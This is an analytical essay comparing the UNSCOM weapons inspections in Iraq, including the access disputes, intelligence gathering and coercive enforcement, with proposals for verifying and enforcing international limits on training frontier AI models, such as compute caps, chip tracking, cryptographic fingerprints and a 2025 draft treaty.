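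The table shows how much this affects inspectors who make surprise visits at random times. The chance that at least one visit falls during the forbidden activity is 1 − e<sup>−d/T</sup>, where *d* is how long the activity lasts and *T* is the average time between visits.

| Forbidden activity | One visit a month on average | One visit a day on average |
|---|---|---|
| Training run, 90 days | 95% | Almost 100% |
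| Chemical production, 30 days | 63% | Almost 100% |
| Chemical production, 14 days | 37% | Almost 100% |
| Copying a finished model, 13 minutes | 0.03% | 0.9% |

These figures are optimistic about inspections, since they assume that a visiting team would recognise what it saw. Even so, more frequent visits solve the problem for factories and training runs, but do almost nothing about the copying of files. Permanent sensors on a data centre's outside connections might detect a large transfer, but not in time for anyone to get the file back.

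This is the main reason to concentrate controls on training, which gives verifiers weeks or months to use their meters, taps and reruns. Petrie and colleagues would also use this period to protect the finished model, with devices that encrypt the weights before the weights leave the sealed hardware, possibly so that only approved devices could decrypt them. A stolen copy would then be useless elsewhere if the developer had trained the model on such hardware and nobody had broken the encryption.

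A violator that copies a model still needs chips to run it. A single copy might be enough to help a small team with one dangerous task, but automating research or serving millions of people would take thousands of chips, which verifiers have some chance of finding. Breakout time therefore depends on what the violator wants to do, and it is shortest for harms that need only a few copies.

Controls on training also have gaps. Ansari describes several ways around a cap, including training a finished model further and training another model on a large model's outputs. Either could take much less computing than training a model from scratch. A developer could also use more computing on each answer, which can improve performance without any training.

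Models built before an agreement would be the hardest case. UNSCOM could demolish Al Hakam, but no inspectorate could collect every copy of a model that a developer had already released. Tools that prove a machine has erased its memory, which Amodo mentions, would help only with machines that verifiers knew about. Governments would therefore have to agree on a training limit before anyone built the kind of model they wanted to prevent.

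## Spying and secrecy in the access disputes of 1996 to 1998

From 1996, UNSCOM increasingly tried to enter sites connected with Saddam Hussein's security, and Iraq repeatedly refused or delayed access. American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons, but they were mostly wrong. Iraqi officials complained that the inspectors were spying for the United States, which turned out to be partly true.

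### Why inspectors depended on government intelligence

Inspectors' right to go anywhere is of little use if they don't know where to look. UNSCOM sent copies of Iraq's first declarations to about 60 governments, Tucker wrote, and some replied with information about sites Iraq had left out. A few governments later shared satellite photographs, defectors' reports and lists of signs that might reveal a weapons plant. Their intelligence officials were reluctant at first because they feared exposing their sources and methods.

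Governments keep secret how much detail their satellites can see, so those that shared satellite photographs with UNSCOM showed them only to the chairman's office and the chief inspectors, who had to give them back. To get pictures it could keep, UNSCOM used a U-2 lent by the United States, which began flying over Iraq from Saudi Arabia in September 1991. UNSCOM received the developed film after each flight and built its own archive. But it told the US government before each flight which places it wanted to photograph, so Washington always knew which sites interested the inspectors.

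UNSCOM set up an Information Assessment Unit in New York to compare the film with inspection reports and with records from companies that had sold equipment to Iraq. By 1996 the unit was choosing most of the sites for no-notice inspections, but it still needed fresh leads. A former inspector wrote in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, that the teams "used up all our good intelligence" while fewer defectors came forward and Iraq learned to counter their methods.

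### Guards, palaces and the February 1998 memorandum

After Hussein Kamel's defection, UNSCOM began to investigate the security services that had hidden Iraq's weapons documents, chiefly the Special Security Organization and the Special Republican Guard, which also protected Saddam. On 11 and 12 June 1996, Iraq turned a team away from several sites. The Security Council deplored the refusal in Resolution 1060. Within two weeks, Rolf Ekeus agreed that only a few inspectors would enter at first when a team visited a site Iraq called sensitive.

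Iraq continued to refuse inspectors access despite the procedures. In June 1997 the Council condemned the new refusals and suspended its regular sanctions reviews until October. When Richard Butler, who had succeeded Ekeus, visited Baghdad that December, Iraqi officials told him that presidential sites were closed to inspectors altogether.

The UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, flew to Baghdad and signed a memorandum with Tariq Aziz on 23 February 1998. Iraq again promised unconditional access. Diplomats would accompany the UNSCOM and IAEA experts at eight presidential sites, and the UN agreed to respect Iraq's concerns about its security, sovereignty and dignity. The Council endorsed the memorandum on 2 March.

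On the first visits, in late March and early April, the teams found that Iraq had largely emptied the buildings. The delay had given it weeks to remove anything it did not want outsiders to see, whether weapons documents or plans of Saddam's living quarters. The compromise protected Iraq's secrets, but as a result the visits could prove almost nothing about its weapons.

### What the United States collected

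According to *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999), inspectors carried commercial radio scanners into Iraq in 1996 and 1997 and recorded the coded communications of Saddam's closest security forces. They sent the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for analysis. UNSCOM's leaders knew about the operation, code-named "Shake the Tree", and had a reason for it, since Iraqi guards used these radios to coordinate hiding material from inspectors.

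Scott Ritter, the American who ran UNSCOM's investigation of Iraqi concealment until he resigned in August 1998, said in a press report archived by the Global Policy Forum that his team threw away anything about Saddam's personal safety. He said the United States pressed Britain and Israel to withdraw their support in March 1998, then took over the eavesdropping with Butler's approval. By July the system was largely automatic, and UNSCOM no longer decided what to keep and what to throw away. The system sent its recordings by satellite to the US National Security Agency, which passed some of them back to UNSCOM, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in The Irish Times' *UN must `act firmly' on US spy charges*.

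A separate operation used UNSCOM's monitoring cameras. When UNSCOM changed how it received pictures from distant sites, American technicians hid antennas in the new equipment, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised by CBS News. The antennas picked up messages between Iraqi commanders and their infantry and armoured units. Springer noted that the operation had nothing to do with banned weapons and that UNSCOM had not been told. An American official told Gellman, the Post's reporter, that Washington had not wanted to depend on a multinational body for access to Iraqi military communications.

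Butler denied in January 1999 that his staff had spied or helped others to spy, saying "Absolutely not!", according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999). The US government also denied misusing the inspections, but an unnamed official soon admitted that the government had collected some military information while taking part in them, and it confirmed the scanner operation that month. Reports conflicted on what Annan knew. Gellman (1999) cited confidants who said he had convincing evidence of the spying, while the Los Angeles Times reported that he had told senior staff he knew nothing of it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Did US use the UN in bid to topple Saddam?*. Ekeus maintained that the UN, not the United States, had run the eavesdropping. The White House and the State Department declined to comment on the alleged use of the cameras for spying, and Annan, Butler and Ekeus all said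 they had not known of it.

The evidence for the scanner operation is strong, because the participants disagreed mainly about who controlled it. The camera story relies on unnamed officials, although the US government did not deny it. Ritter's most serious claim, that a team that included nine CIA officials might have organised a coup attempt in June 1996, has much weaker support, and CBS News noted that he did not prove all his claims.

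According to a commentary in The Intercept, the US Air Force later confirmed that it had used UNSCOM's inspection data to choose targets for the bombing of December 1998, which hit many sites unrelated to banned weapons.

### Two kinds of secret in the same buildings

Iraq had assigned the same people to hide weapons documents and to protect Saddam. To learn how the Special Security Organization moved files around Baghdad, inspectors had to study its buildings, vehicles and staff, and a coup plotter would have wanted the same information. Ritter recalled reading a logbook that showed how presidential convoys worked.

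Saddam was in real danger, because the United States was running a covert campaign to overthrow him. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) cites captured recordings in which Saddam and his officials discussed whether an inspection request would threaten the regime, and reports that almost all the obstruction occurred at sites connected with his security. In December 1998, President Bill Clinton justified bombing Iraq partly by pointing out that it had kept inspectors out of the ruling party's headquarters. The CIA later concluded that Saddam had been inside and had not wanted the inspectors to know where he was.

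Iraq had a reason to refuse inspectors access whether it was hiding weapons or protecting its ruler, so a refusal was weak evidence of weapons. Suppose a government hiding weapons in a palace would turn inspectors away nine times in ten, and one only protecting its ruler would do so eight times in ten. An analyst who began with even odds that the palace held weapons should move to only 53 per cent after a refusal. If a government with no weapons there would refuse only one time in ten, the same refusal should raise the estimate to 90 per cent. American officials generally reasoned as if a government with no weapons to hide would rarely refuse.

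The inspectors had some excuse for treating blocked access as a sign of prohibited items, since in the early years Iraq's obstruction and lies had concealed real weapons programmes. They had no good way to notice when this stopped being true. Coe and Vaynman's explanation of Iraqi obstruction fits the years after 1995 much better than the years before.

### The transparency-security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman use the Iraqi case to support a general theory of why arms agreements are rare. The monitoring state needs enough access to catch cheating, but the same access may show it how to attack the other side or win an arms race. Coe and Vaynman call this conflict the transparency-security trade-off. An agreement is possible only if some level of access would prove compliance without endangering the monitored state.

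Their model makes the lower limit precise. Leaving out a small discount for delay, a state will keep its promise if

*[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.*

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect one that has not yet succeeded. S is the value both sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, G is what a successful cheater gains compared with being punished, and k is what the cheater gives up by trying. The left side is the chance that the cheating is discovered, multiplied by the most the cheater could lose. The right side is the expected profit from cheating.

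With S = 2, G = 10 and k = 0.2, monitors must be able to detect a secret programme at least a third of the time if it has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period. If that chance doubles to 20 per cent with nothing else changed, they must be able to detect it 88 per cent of the time. A technology that lets a cheater move faster therefore requires much more intrusive checking.

The upper limit on access depends on how tempted the monitoring state is to attack. Once inspectors have learned enough, their government may do better by attacking than by keeping the agreement. An inspected state that foresees this will refuse them entry. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq's lower limit was above its upper one, so no level of access would have satisfied both governments. They add that without the trade-off, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened.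 This claim is bold because it assumes that the United States would have accepted a clean result. Their model also assumes that monitors never accuse an innocent state, but a false accusation is roughly what went wrong in Iraq.

The trade-off between inspection and secrecy is not always as severe as it was in Iraq. Between the world wars, Britain, the United States and other powers agreed to limit large warships because spies and newspapers could count them without inspections. Limits on aircraft would have needed inspections, which Britain feared would expose the "bareness of the cupboard" in its own defences. In the 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty allowed much less access. At one missile factory,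 a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

### What an AI inspection could expose

Harack and colleagues apply the trade-off to AI and cite Saddam's obstruction of UNSCOM as a severe case. They say the risk depends on how sensitive the exposed information is, how much a check reveals beyond what it needs to, and how much the rival already knows from its own spying.

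By these standards, model weights are among the most harmful things an inspector could expose. UNSCOM's files could help a foreign air force hit Iraqi buildings, but a rival that copied a model's weights would have the capability itself and could run the model immediately. Training methods would give a rival less than the weights would, but they are easier to smuggle out, because an engineer who reads a page of code may remember the idea behind it, which a search at the exit would not find.

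Data centres that do military work raise the same problem that UNSCOM met at the palaces. One might train civilian models on one floor and plan air operations on another, and inspectors checking for a forbidden training run would want access to both. Even a record of when the machines were busy could reveal preparations for an attack. Harack and colleagues therefore advise governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive equipment such as advanced military hardware. Separation would also make refusals easier to interpret, since a government that shut inspectors out of an ordinary commercial data centre could not plausibly claim to be protecting military secrets.

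Chip locations are also sensitive. Inspectors would want to confirm that every chip is where its owner said it was, but an army that depends on those chips will not want a rival to have the list, especially after what happened to sites that UNSCOM had visited. Harack and colleagues suggest that verifiers could inspect the hardware, fit it with monitoring devices and then let its owner move it to an undisclosed place.

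Companies would worry mostly about competitors. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be milder where civilian firms own the sites and a free press already reports on most of what happens there. American AI firms partly fit this description, but some of them also work for the US military. A country may also worry, as Britain did between the wars, that an inspection would show how far behind it is.

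*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require its inspection agency to take every precaution with commercial and industrial secrets. But it would also have the agency give the United States and China declarations, monitoring data and inspection results to support their own verification. Each government would have to assume that the other's intelligence services would read whatever it gave the agency. For AI, a system in which the agency never holds the secrets would therefore protect them better than a promise of confidentiality.

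### Tests that reveal only a result

Harack and colleagues describe how such a system might work. As a developer's machines run, they produce cryptographic commitments, the digital fingerprints described earlier for developers' logs. Existing security features in the chips or new devices on the network could produce them. The verifiers receive the fingerprints while the developer keeps the data. Later the developer takes the data to a neutral data centre that both sides have helped to build and guard. Computers there check that the data matches the fingerprints, run the agreed tests, and report the outcome without showing anyone the data.

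A result could be just a statement that a developer trained a model with fewer than a set number of operations, without the exact figure, as Petrie and colleagues propose for their sealed chips. The INF Treaty's sensor worked on the same principle. A single yes or no cannot contain a model's weights, but verifiers who could choose their questions freely could learn much more, since ten such answers can narrow a secret number to about a thousandth of its possible range. The parties would therefore have to fix the questions, or at least the number of them, in advance.

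The two sides will also dispute the content of tests. A verifier wants to keep some tests secret so that a developer cannot train a model to pass them, but the developer will suspect that a secret test is really a program for extracting information. Harack and colleagues hope the two sides could examine each other's code inside the same protected system, though they acknowledge that no approach will be perfect.

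### Trusting the hardware

UNSCOM's cameras show why a government might refuse monitoring of its AI data centres. Iraq had accepted the cameras to monitor factories, but American technicians reportedly turned the equipment that transmitted the pictures into a listening post. A device that reads all the traffic in an AI data centre would give spies a far better chance to steal something valuable.

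Neither side can open the device and fully check it, because, as Harack and colleagues write, nobody can verify the full structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. The parties could destroy a random sample, but sampling works badly when one bad device is enough to do harm. If one of 1,000 devices has a hidden transmitter and inspectors take apart 100 at random, they have a 10 per cent chance of finding it.

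Harack and colleagues think devices outside the AI chips are more promising, because they can be simple and made with older manufacturing technology. The two sides could make them together or test them thoroughly, and a focused effort might produce some types within months. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a conference paper, builds on such proposals and goes further, aiming to fingerprint everything that enters or leaves an AI cluster without relying on a processor that both sides trust.

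Limiting what a device can send out would reduce the need for trust. A device that could send only one 32-byte fingerprint an hour would need more than three million years to leak a terabyte of model weights. But encryption keys are also often 32 bytes long, so a corrupted device could leak one in a single message, and a spy who had already intercepted encrypted data could then read it. The operator would need to be able to check that each outgoing message was a genuine fingerprint. Harack and colleagues also suggest running the chip-based and network-based systems side by side, so that someone who corrupted one would still have to defeat the other.

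The government hosting the neutral data centre could seize it. Placing the centre in a third country only helps if each side trusts that country to resist pressure from the other.

### Who employs the inspectors

UNSCOM's inspectors were mostly experts lent by governments, often from national weapons laboratories, for a few weeks at a time. They had the legal status of UN officials and were ordered not to take instructions from any government, but those orders could not stop a government from lending a technician who already worked for its intelligence service. Tucker, a former inspector, thought most teams came to identify strongly with the UN's mission, but that national interests still influenced many members, perhaps unconsciously.

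The Security Council tried to fix this when it created UNMOVIC, whose staff worked under UN contracts. Hans Blix accepted intelligence from governments but insisted that inspectors give none in return. These changes made UNMOVIC harder to accuse of spying, but they also meant losing some of the people who knew Iraq best.

An AI inspectorate would find it harder to be independent. Many of the people who understand frontier training work for a handful of American and Chinese developers, and would probably return to them after serving as inspectors. Petrie and colleagues doubt that the major powers could find a third party they all trusted, so they want verification to rely on hardware instead. Ansari thinks on-site inspections of data centres are already feasible, but cites an assessment that the most demanding audits, designed to detect active deception, are not yet technically or organisationally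 possible.

Rivals could instead inspect each other directly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the INF Treaty. This may be safer than using a supposedly neutral inspector, who may get access that nobody would give an adversary. Engineers who expect a hostile inspector will design the visit so that a spy learns little. For AI, a few specialists from each side could examine the raw evidence inside the neutral data centre and leave with only a joint finding. If they disagreed, their governments would learn which rule was in dispute, and would then have to decide how much more to reveal to settle it.

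## Threats, sanctions and the end of inspections in 1998

UNSCOM had the legal right to enter any building in Iraq, but it had no troops to force its way in when Iraqi guards refused. It depended on the Security Council, which could threaten military action or keep economic sanctions in place. In the early 1990s, threats usually got the inspectors in, though sometimes too late. By the end of 1998, neither threats nor sanctions were working, and the inspectors had left Iraq.

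In *Coercive Disarmament in Iran*, an essay on how the war with Iran might end, Duelfer argues that the Iraqi inspections were coercive disarmament rather than arms control in the usual sense. Iraq accepted the inspectors as a condition of a ceasefire, so a breach could restart the war. An agreement that the United States and China negotiated as equals would not carry that threat.

### The car park and the Agriculture Ministry

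In September 1991 a team of 44 inspectors led by David Kay made surprise searches in Baghdad and found many documents on Iraq's efforts to build a nuclear bomb. Iraqi officials confiscated some of them. When the inspectors found a second set, they refused to give it up, and Iraqi soldiers would not let them leave with it. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Ends Siege of U.N. Nuclear Arms Inspectors* reported that the team spent four days in a car park, sleeping in cars and buses, and that Kay announced the end of the siege to CNN by mobile telephone.

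Iraq gave way after the president of the Security Council threatened enforcement action, according to the United Nations. The foreign ministers of all five permanent members also jointly condemned the obstruction. The inspectors kept the documents but agreed to make an inventory and give Iraq copies. The Christian Science Monitor's *UN Inspection Team Hails Compromise From Iraqi Leadership* reported that Rolf Ekeus called his concessions modest.

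The next long standoff went worse for the inspectors. In July 1992 UNSCOM had what it considered reliable information that the Ministry of Agriculture held archives on banned programmes. Iraq refused to let a team in, and the inspectors watched the building from outside for 17 days, until harassment drove them away. The United States, Britain and France were preparing to give Iraq 72 hours to open the building or face attack, according to The Independent, when Iraq agreed to a visit. The Christian Science Monitor's *An Airstrike Is Avoided, But Iraq Conflicts Loom Over Future UN Inspections* reported that Ekeus conceded the talk of military action had probably helped. In return for Iraq's agreement, the team sent to search the ministry included no one from the United States or any other country in the Gulf War coalition.

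The team found nothing directly related to banned weapons, and Iraq's official press claimed a victory, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UN Inspectors Come Up Empty* (1992). UNSCOM concluded that its findings inside were consistent with Iraq having removed material during the delay.

In 1991 the inspectors already had the papers when the standoff began, so the Council only had to get them out of the car park. In 1992 any papers were still inside the ministry, and Iraq had three weeks to move them. Digital evidence would disappear much faster, which is another reason for AI verifiers to collect fingerprints of developers' logs before any dispute begins.

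Force worked again in January 1993. After Iraq barred UNSCOM's aircraft and ignored two Council warnings, France, Britain and the United States bombed sites in southern Iraq. Iraq then told UNSCOM that its flights could resume. That summer Iraq refused to allow cameras at two missile test stands, but accepted them after another warning. French pilots had helped enforce the inspectors' rights in January, but five years later France opposed even a promise to use force automatically.

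### The promise to lift sanctions

Sanctions were supposed to work alongside these threats. Under paragraph 22 of Resolution 687, the ban on buying Iraqi oil would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had met its weapons obligations. Oil was Iraq's main source of income, so the government had a clear reason to satisfy the inspectors. Another paragraph covered the sale of goods to Iraq, for which the Council would also consider the government's general conduct and its compliance with other resolutions.

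The United States made that promise much less believable. In her *Policy Speech on Iraq* (1997), given at Georgetown University that March, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. She said Iraq had to comply with every resolution and prove its peaceful intentions, but that the evidence showed Saddam's intentions would never be peaceful. She suggested that a change of government could change American policy. Iraq complained to the Council the next day, in its *Letter dated 27 March 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1997), that this contradicted paragraph 22, and on the oil embargo it had the better legal argument.

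In February 1998, after Kofi Annan had negotiated access to the presidential sites, the Clinton administration said it would block any easing of sanctions even if Iraq kept the new agreement. A spokesman said lifting sanctions was "a long way off" and mentioned 600 missing Kuwaitis among the unresolved issues, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Albright Says Iraq Deal Satisfies Main U.S. Goals*.

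A simple inequality shows what this did to Iraq's incentives. Iraq has reason to comply if

*pV + qA > C.*

Iraq should comply if pV + qA is at least C. V is the value of sanctions relief, and p is how much compliance raises the chance of relief. A is the damage an attack would do, and q is how much refusal raises the chance of an attack. C is the harm Iraq suffers by complying, including the danger of exposing Saddam's security arrangements. Suppose V and A are both 10 and C is 4. If compliance raises the chance of relief by 60 percentage points, Iraq should comply even without a threat. If it raises that chance by only 10 points, Iraq should comply only if refusal raises the chance of an attack by at least 30 points. If Iraq expects the United States to attack whatever it does, q is zero and the size of the threat makes no difference.

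There is some evidence that the promise of sanctions relief influenced Iraq, which made its first admission about its biological weapons program in July 1995 while bargaining for an end to sanctions. But Iraq had lied for four years before that, when the promise was still fairly believable. Patrick Clawson, a Middle East specialist who contributed to the Carnegie Endowment's *Iraq: A New Approach* (2002), doubted that any reward would have worked, because he thought Saddam's ambitions were too grand to satisfy. He also pointed out that Saddam had endured sanctions longer than other governments could maintain them.

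### How the Security Council divided

In another of the Carnegie papers, Joseph Cirincione traced how sanctions came to divide the Council. As conditions for ordinary Iraqis got worse, Russia, China and France took up their cause. In 1996 Iraq accepted the oil-for-food programme, which let it sell oil under UN supervision to pay for essential goods. Iraq could choose its trading partners, and gave profitable contracts to countries whose support it wanted. The programme eased some suffering but made full sanctions relief less urgent for the Iraqi government.

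In October 1997 the Council threatened Iraq with further sanctions in Resolution 1134, and five of its fifteen members abstained, among them France, Russia and China. Six days later Iraq announced that it would no longer deal with UNSCOM's American staff. The Council banned the officials responsible from travelling, but Russia negotiated the inspectors' return. After the February 1998 agreement, the United States and Britain wanted advance authority to bomb Iraq if it broke the agreement. France refused to accept anything that could lead to automatic military action.

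In June 1997 the Security Council penalized Iraq by suspending reviews of the sanctions. This was an odd choice, because it postponed the sanctions relief that was supposed to persuade Iraq to cooperate.

### December 1998 and the years without inspectors

Iraq's cooperation briefly improved in the spring of 1998. Richard Butler reported in May that access was good enough to end the travel ban, and in June he and Tariq Aziz agreed on six weeks of work on the remaining weapons questions. In early August, Aziz demanded that Butler certify Iraq as disarmed. When Butler refused, Iraq suspended inspections. According to the United Nations, the Council responded in September by halting the sanctions reviews again.

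On 31 October Iraq stopped cooperating altogether. The same day, Bill Clinton signed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made it American policy to support Saddam's removal. According to The Irish Times' *The key dates in the arms dispute*, Iraq let inspections resume 14 days later. American and British air strikes were imminent, so Iraq had again given way under threat.

The inspections ended after Butler reported on 15 December that Iraq was not cooperating fully. The IAEA, by contrast, reported that Iraq had cooperated enough for the agency's own work to go ahead. The United States and Britain then bombed Iraq for four days in Operation Desert Fox.

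The threat of attack had kept inspectors in Iraq. Once the United States had attacked, it could no longer demand access in exchange for holding off, and Iraq had little reason to let inspectors back in. Cirincione wrote that Desert Fox was an attempt to damage Iraq's weapons programmes directly rather than to make Iraq comply, and that American threats diminished afterwards. The bombing also angered the other permanent members of the Security Council, and reports of spying ended what support UNSCOM had left.

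The UN Security Council took almost a year to replace UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, and France, Russia and China abstained on the vote. In the autumn of 2000, the Council's sanctions committee could not agree on how to respond when Iraq restored international air links. UN weapons inspectors stayed out of Iraq for almost four years, so foreign governments lost their best source of information about the country. The Iraq Survey Group later found that Iraq's main weapons programmes had already ended.

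### Carnegie's plan for inspections backed by an army

By the summer of 2002 the Bush administration was openly considering an invasion. Jessica Mathews, Carnegie's president, proposed "coercive inspections" as an alternative. The Council would authorise a multinational force to get inspectors into any site at any time, and if Iraq obstructed them, the United States would be free to overthrow Saddam. In return, Washington would promise not to attack while the inspections were working. Mathews insisted that Iraq had to believe this promise, or it would have no reason to comply. In the inequality above, this meant making q as large as possible.

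Charles Boyd, a retired US Air Force general, wanted the force to include an armoured cavalry regiment on the Jordanian border, one or two air-mobile brigades in eastern Turkey, and at least two more brigades in Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. The force would stop Iraqi troops and aircraft from moving around a site during an inspection. Aircraft would have to be able to enforce such a ban over two thirds of the country for up to 24 hours. The chief inspector would decide when to take soldiers along, and could instead withdraw his team and call for an air strike on a site. Boyd thought the disarmament phase would take less than two years, but he and Mathews both opposed a fixed deadline, which would have encouraged Iraq to stall.

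Boyd wanted the force to be small enough not to look like an invasion but able to turn into one quickly. Saddam would have found it hard to tell whether the troops on his borders had come to protect inspectors or to remove him. Mathews also assumed that Saddam would never willingly stop pursuing banned weapons. But if he was mainly protecting himself by then, armed teams searching his palaces would have made compliance more dangerous for him.

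The penalty was also all or nothing. Boyd wanted any major incident, or any pattern of obstruction, to lead to a full invasion, but Iraq had obstructed inspectors in small ways for years. A government whose only penalty is invasion must either ignore a minor breach or start a war over it.

The Security Council never created the force. It strengthened the inspectors' legal rights that November, and the threat came instead from the American troops gathering for a possible invasion. Iraq let the inspectors back in.

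### What a violation would cost a great power

In 1991, Iraq had lost a war, depended on oil exports that the UN Security Council could block, and had no vote on the Council. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and each can veto any Council resolution against it. They could sanction each other, but each depends on goods the other supplies. An AI agreement between them would therefore need a way to penalize violations without the Council.

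In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligent AI as an extinction risk, published a detailed proposal for such an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Within 120 days, each party would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a declared, monitored facility.

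At 40 per cent of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to complete a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so the cluster limit is sensible. But about 320 H100s could complete the run in 90 days on roughly half a megawatt, far too little power for a satellite to detect. Verifiers would have to rely on chip tracking, informants and inspections.

An Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, would oversee a technical body. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to give written approval on site for each training run above the lower threshold. Each country would also do its own verification.

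A party that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection, a visit to a place it chose. The drafters say they modelled this on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they reversed the default. The convention lets a challenge inspection go ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, while the draft requires a consensus to approve one, so China would have to agree to its own inspection.

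Even an approved inspection might come too late, because the inspected state would have 24 hours to let the team in. Officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site during that time, but this would not stop anyone from erasing files or sending them over a network. The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country. If satellite screening produced 40 false alarms for every real site, as in the earlier example, inspectors would need about two years to visit them all.

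An accused party would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council could then require more monitoring, make the violator give up chips, or call for sanctions. These decisions would also need consensus, so the United States and China could each block any penalty against themselves.

Individual governments could still act alone. If there were credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, any party could take "Protective Actions", including sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and military strikes. Except in emergencies, it should first try sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The other parties would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. In a dispute between the two great powers, the accused could veto joint measures under the draft, which would leave the other with unilateral measures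 that could start a war between nuclear powers.

The drafters cite UNSCOM and Desert Fox as precedents for Protective Actions, but caution that a precedent shows only that something can happen, not that it will work. Desert Fox is a discouraging precedent because it left the attackers knowing less about Iraq than before.

Parties would deny AI chips and chip-making equipment to countries that did not join the agreement, and those countries could face Protective Actions too. A party could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Smaller countries would have no veto and would face penalties for staying out, so their position would be closer to Iraq's than to China's.

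The table compares this draft with the Iraqi inspections and with the INF Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles.

| | Iraq, from 1991 | INF Treaty, 1987 | Draft AI treaty, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the terms arose | The Council imposed them after a war | Two equals negotiated them | The United States and China would lead the negotiations |
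| Who inspects | UNSCOM and the IAEA | Each side inspects the other | Mainly American and Chinese inspectors |
| Where they can go | Anywhere | Sites listed under the treaty | Declared sites, and others by consensus |
| Who can legally stop a visit | Nobody | Nobody, within a yearly quota | Either the United States or China |
| Main penalty | Sanctions and bombing | Withdrawal by the other side | Sanctions, then sabotage or strikes |

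### Inspections that start automatically

Past treaties offer some evidence about which arrangements states accept. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, published by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in June 2026, analyses 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, using an Uppsala University database that covers 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, states inspected each other directly in 95 per cent of cases. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international organisation 47.4 per cent of the time, against 4.9 per cent for bilateral ones. Counts as small as 9 in 19 and 2 in 41 would produce these last two percentages, so a few cases might change them noticeably.

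International inspectors also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors that states sent to each other. All ten clauses forbidding interference with other states' satellites and similar means of collecting information were in bilateral treaties. The second finding may reflect how the database classifies clauses, because the AI treaty's drafters point to similar language in the multilateral Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

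Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new international inspectorate for a multilateral AI treaty. It would mainly monitor power-grid data, chip exports, patterns of cloud use and information that companies volunteer, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. They expect hiring to be difficult because inspectors at existing agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies can earn $500,000 to $3 million. The inspectorate would also have to revise its procedures continually as AI changed.

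They also argue that states historically do not call for a challenge inspection when a great power protects the violator. They give no figures, and the claim is hard to test. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whether the suspect was protected or not, so protection may be only one of several reasons for the reluctance. But the concern is reasonable for AI, because the most likely violators would be great powers themselves.

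One proposed remedy is to inspect automatically whenever monitoring shows an anomaly in a country's computing, so that no government has to make an accusation. This would work only if false alarms were rare. If the inspectorate checked 1,000 data centres once a month, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce 120 needless inspections a year. To keep the number below 20, the rate would have to be lower than 1 in 600.

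UNSCOM's chairman already had much of the power that automatic inspections would provide. He could send a team to any site without waiting for a government to accuse Iraq, but Iraq still left his inspectors stuck outside locked gates. The difficulty came when the Security Council had to agree on how to respond to a refusal. Automatic inspections would face the same difficulty unless a refusal triggered an automatic penalty.

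An automatic penalty might be easier to accept for AI than it was for Iraq, because it could be much smaller. France would not commit itself to bombing in 1998, whereas an AI agreement could, for example, temporarily shut down the chips at the disputed site. The drafters of the AI treaty mention two ways to arrange this but left both out of their text. Each government could hold a switch that disabled the other's large clusters, or new chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep running. Both ideas carry the risks of outside control described earlier.

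### Can shared danger replace coercion?

Great powers are hard to coerce. The drafters respond that an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten everyone, including the country that built it. A government that believed this would have little reason to cheat. South Africa, which had chosen on its own to give up its nuclear weapons, let inspectors in without any threat of bombing.

The argument depends on how likely each government thinks a disaster is. Suppose a secret project would bring its government a gain W if it went well and a loss D if it ended in catastrophe, with probability p. The danger alone would deter the government if

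*pD > (1 − p)W.*

At a 10 per cent risk, the loss would have to be more than nine times the gain, and at 1 per cent more than 99 times. Human extinction would plausibly be a large enough loss in either case. But a government that thought it could control the system, or that its rivals were exaggerating the danger, might put the risk close to zero.

Suspicion weakens the argument further. If Chinese leaders expected the United States to build the system secretly anyway, holding back would leave China behind without removing the danger. Each side therefore needs evidence of the other's restraint before the shared danger can deter it. The drafters accept that some leaders might wrongly see superintelligence as beneficial, so they include strikes as a last resort. A sense of shared danger would make an agreement easier to enforce, but even its strongest advocates do not rely on it alone.

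### Can reciprocal access replace coercion?

Under the INF Treaty, neither side could force its way into the other's missile sites. For thirteen years, about thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked what left the gate, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Each government knew that if it shut out the other's inspectors, it would probably lose its own access. Iraq had no inspectors in other countries, so it had no comparable reason to keep admitting them.

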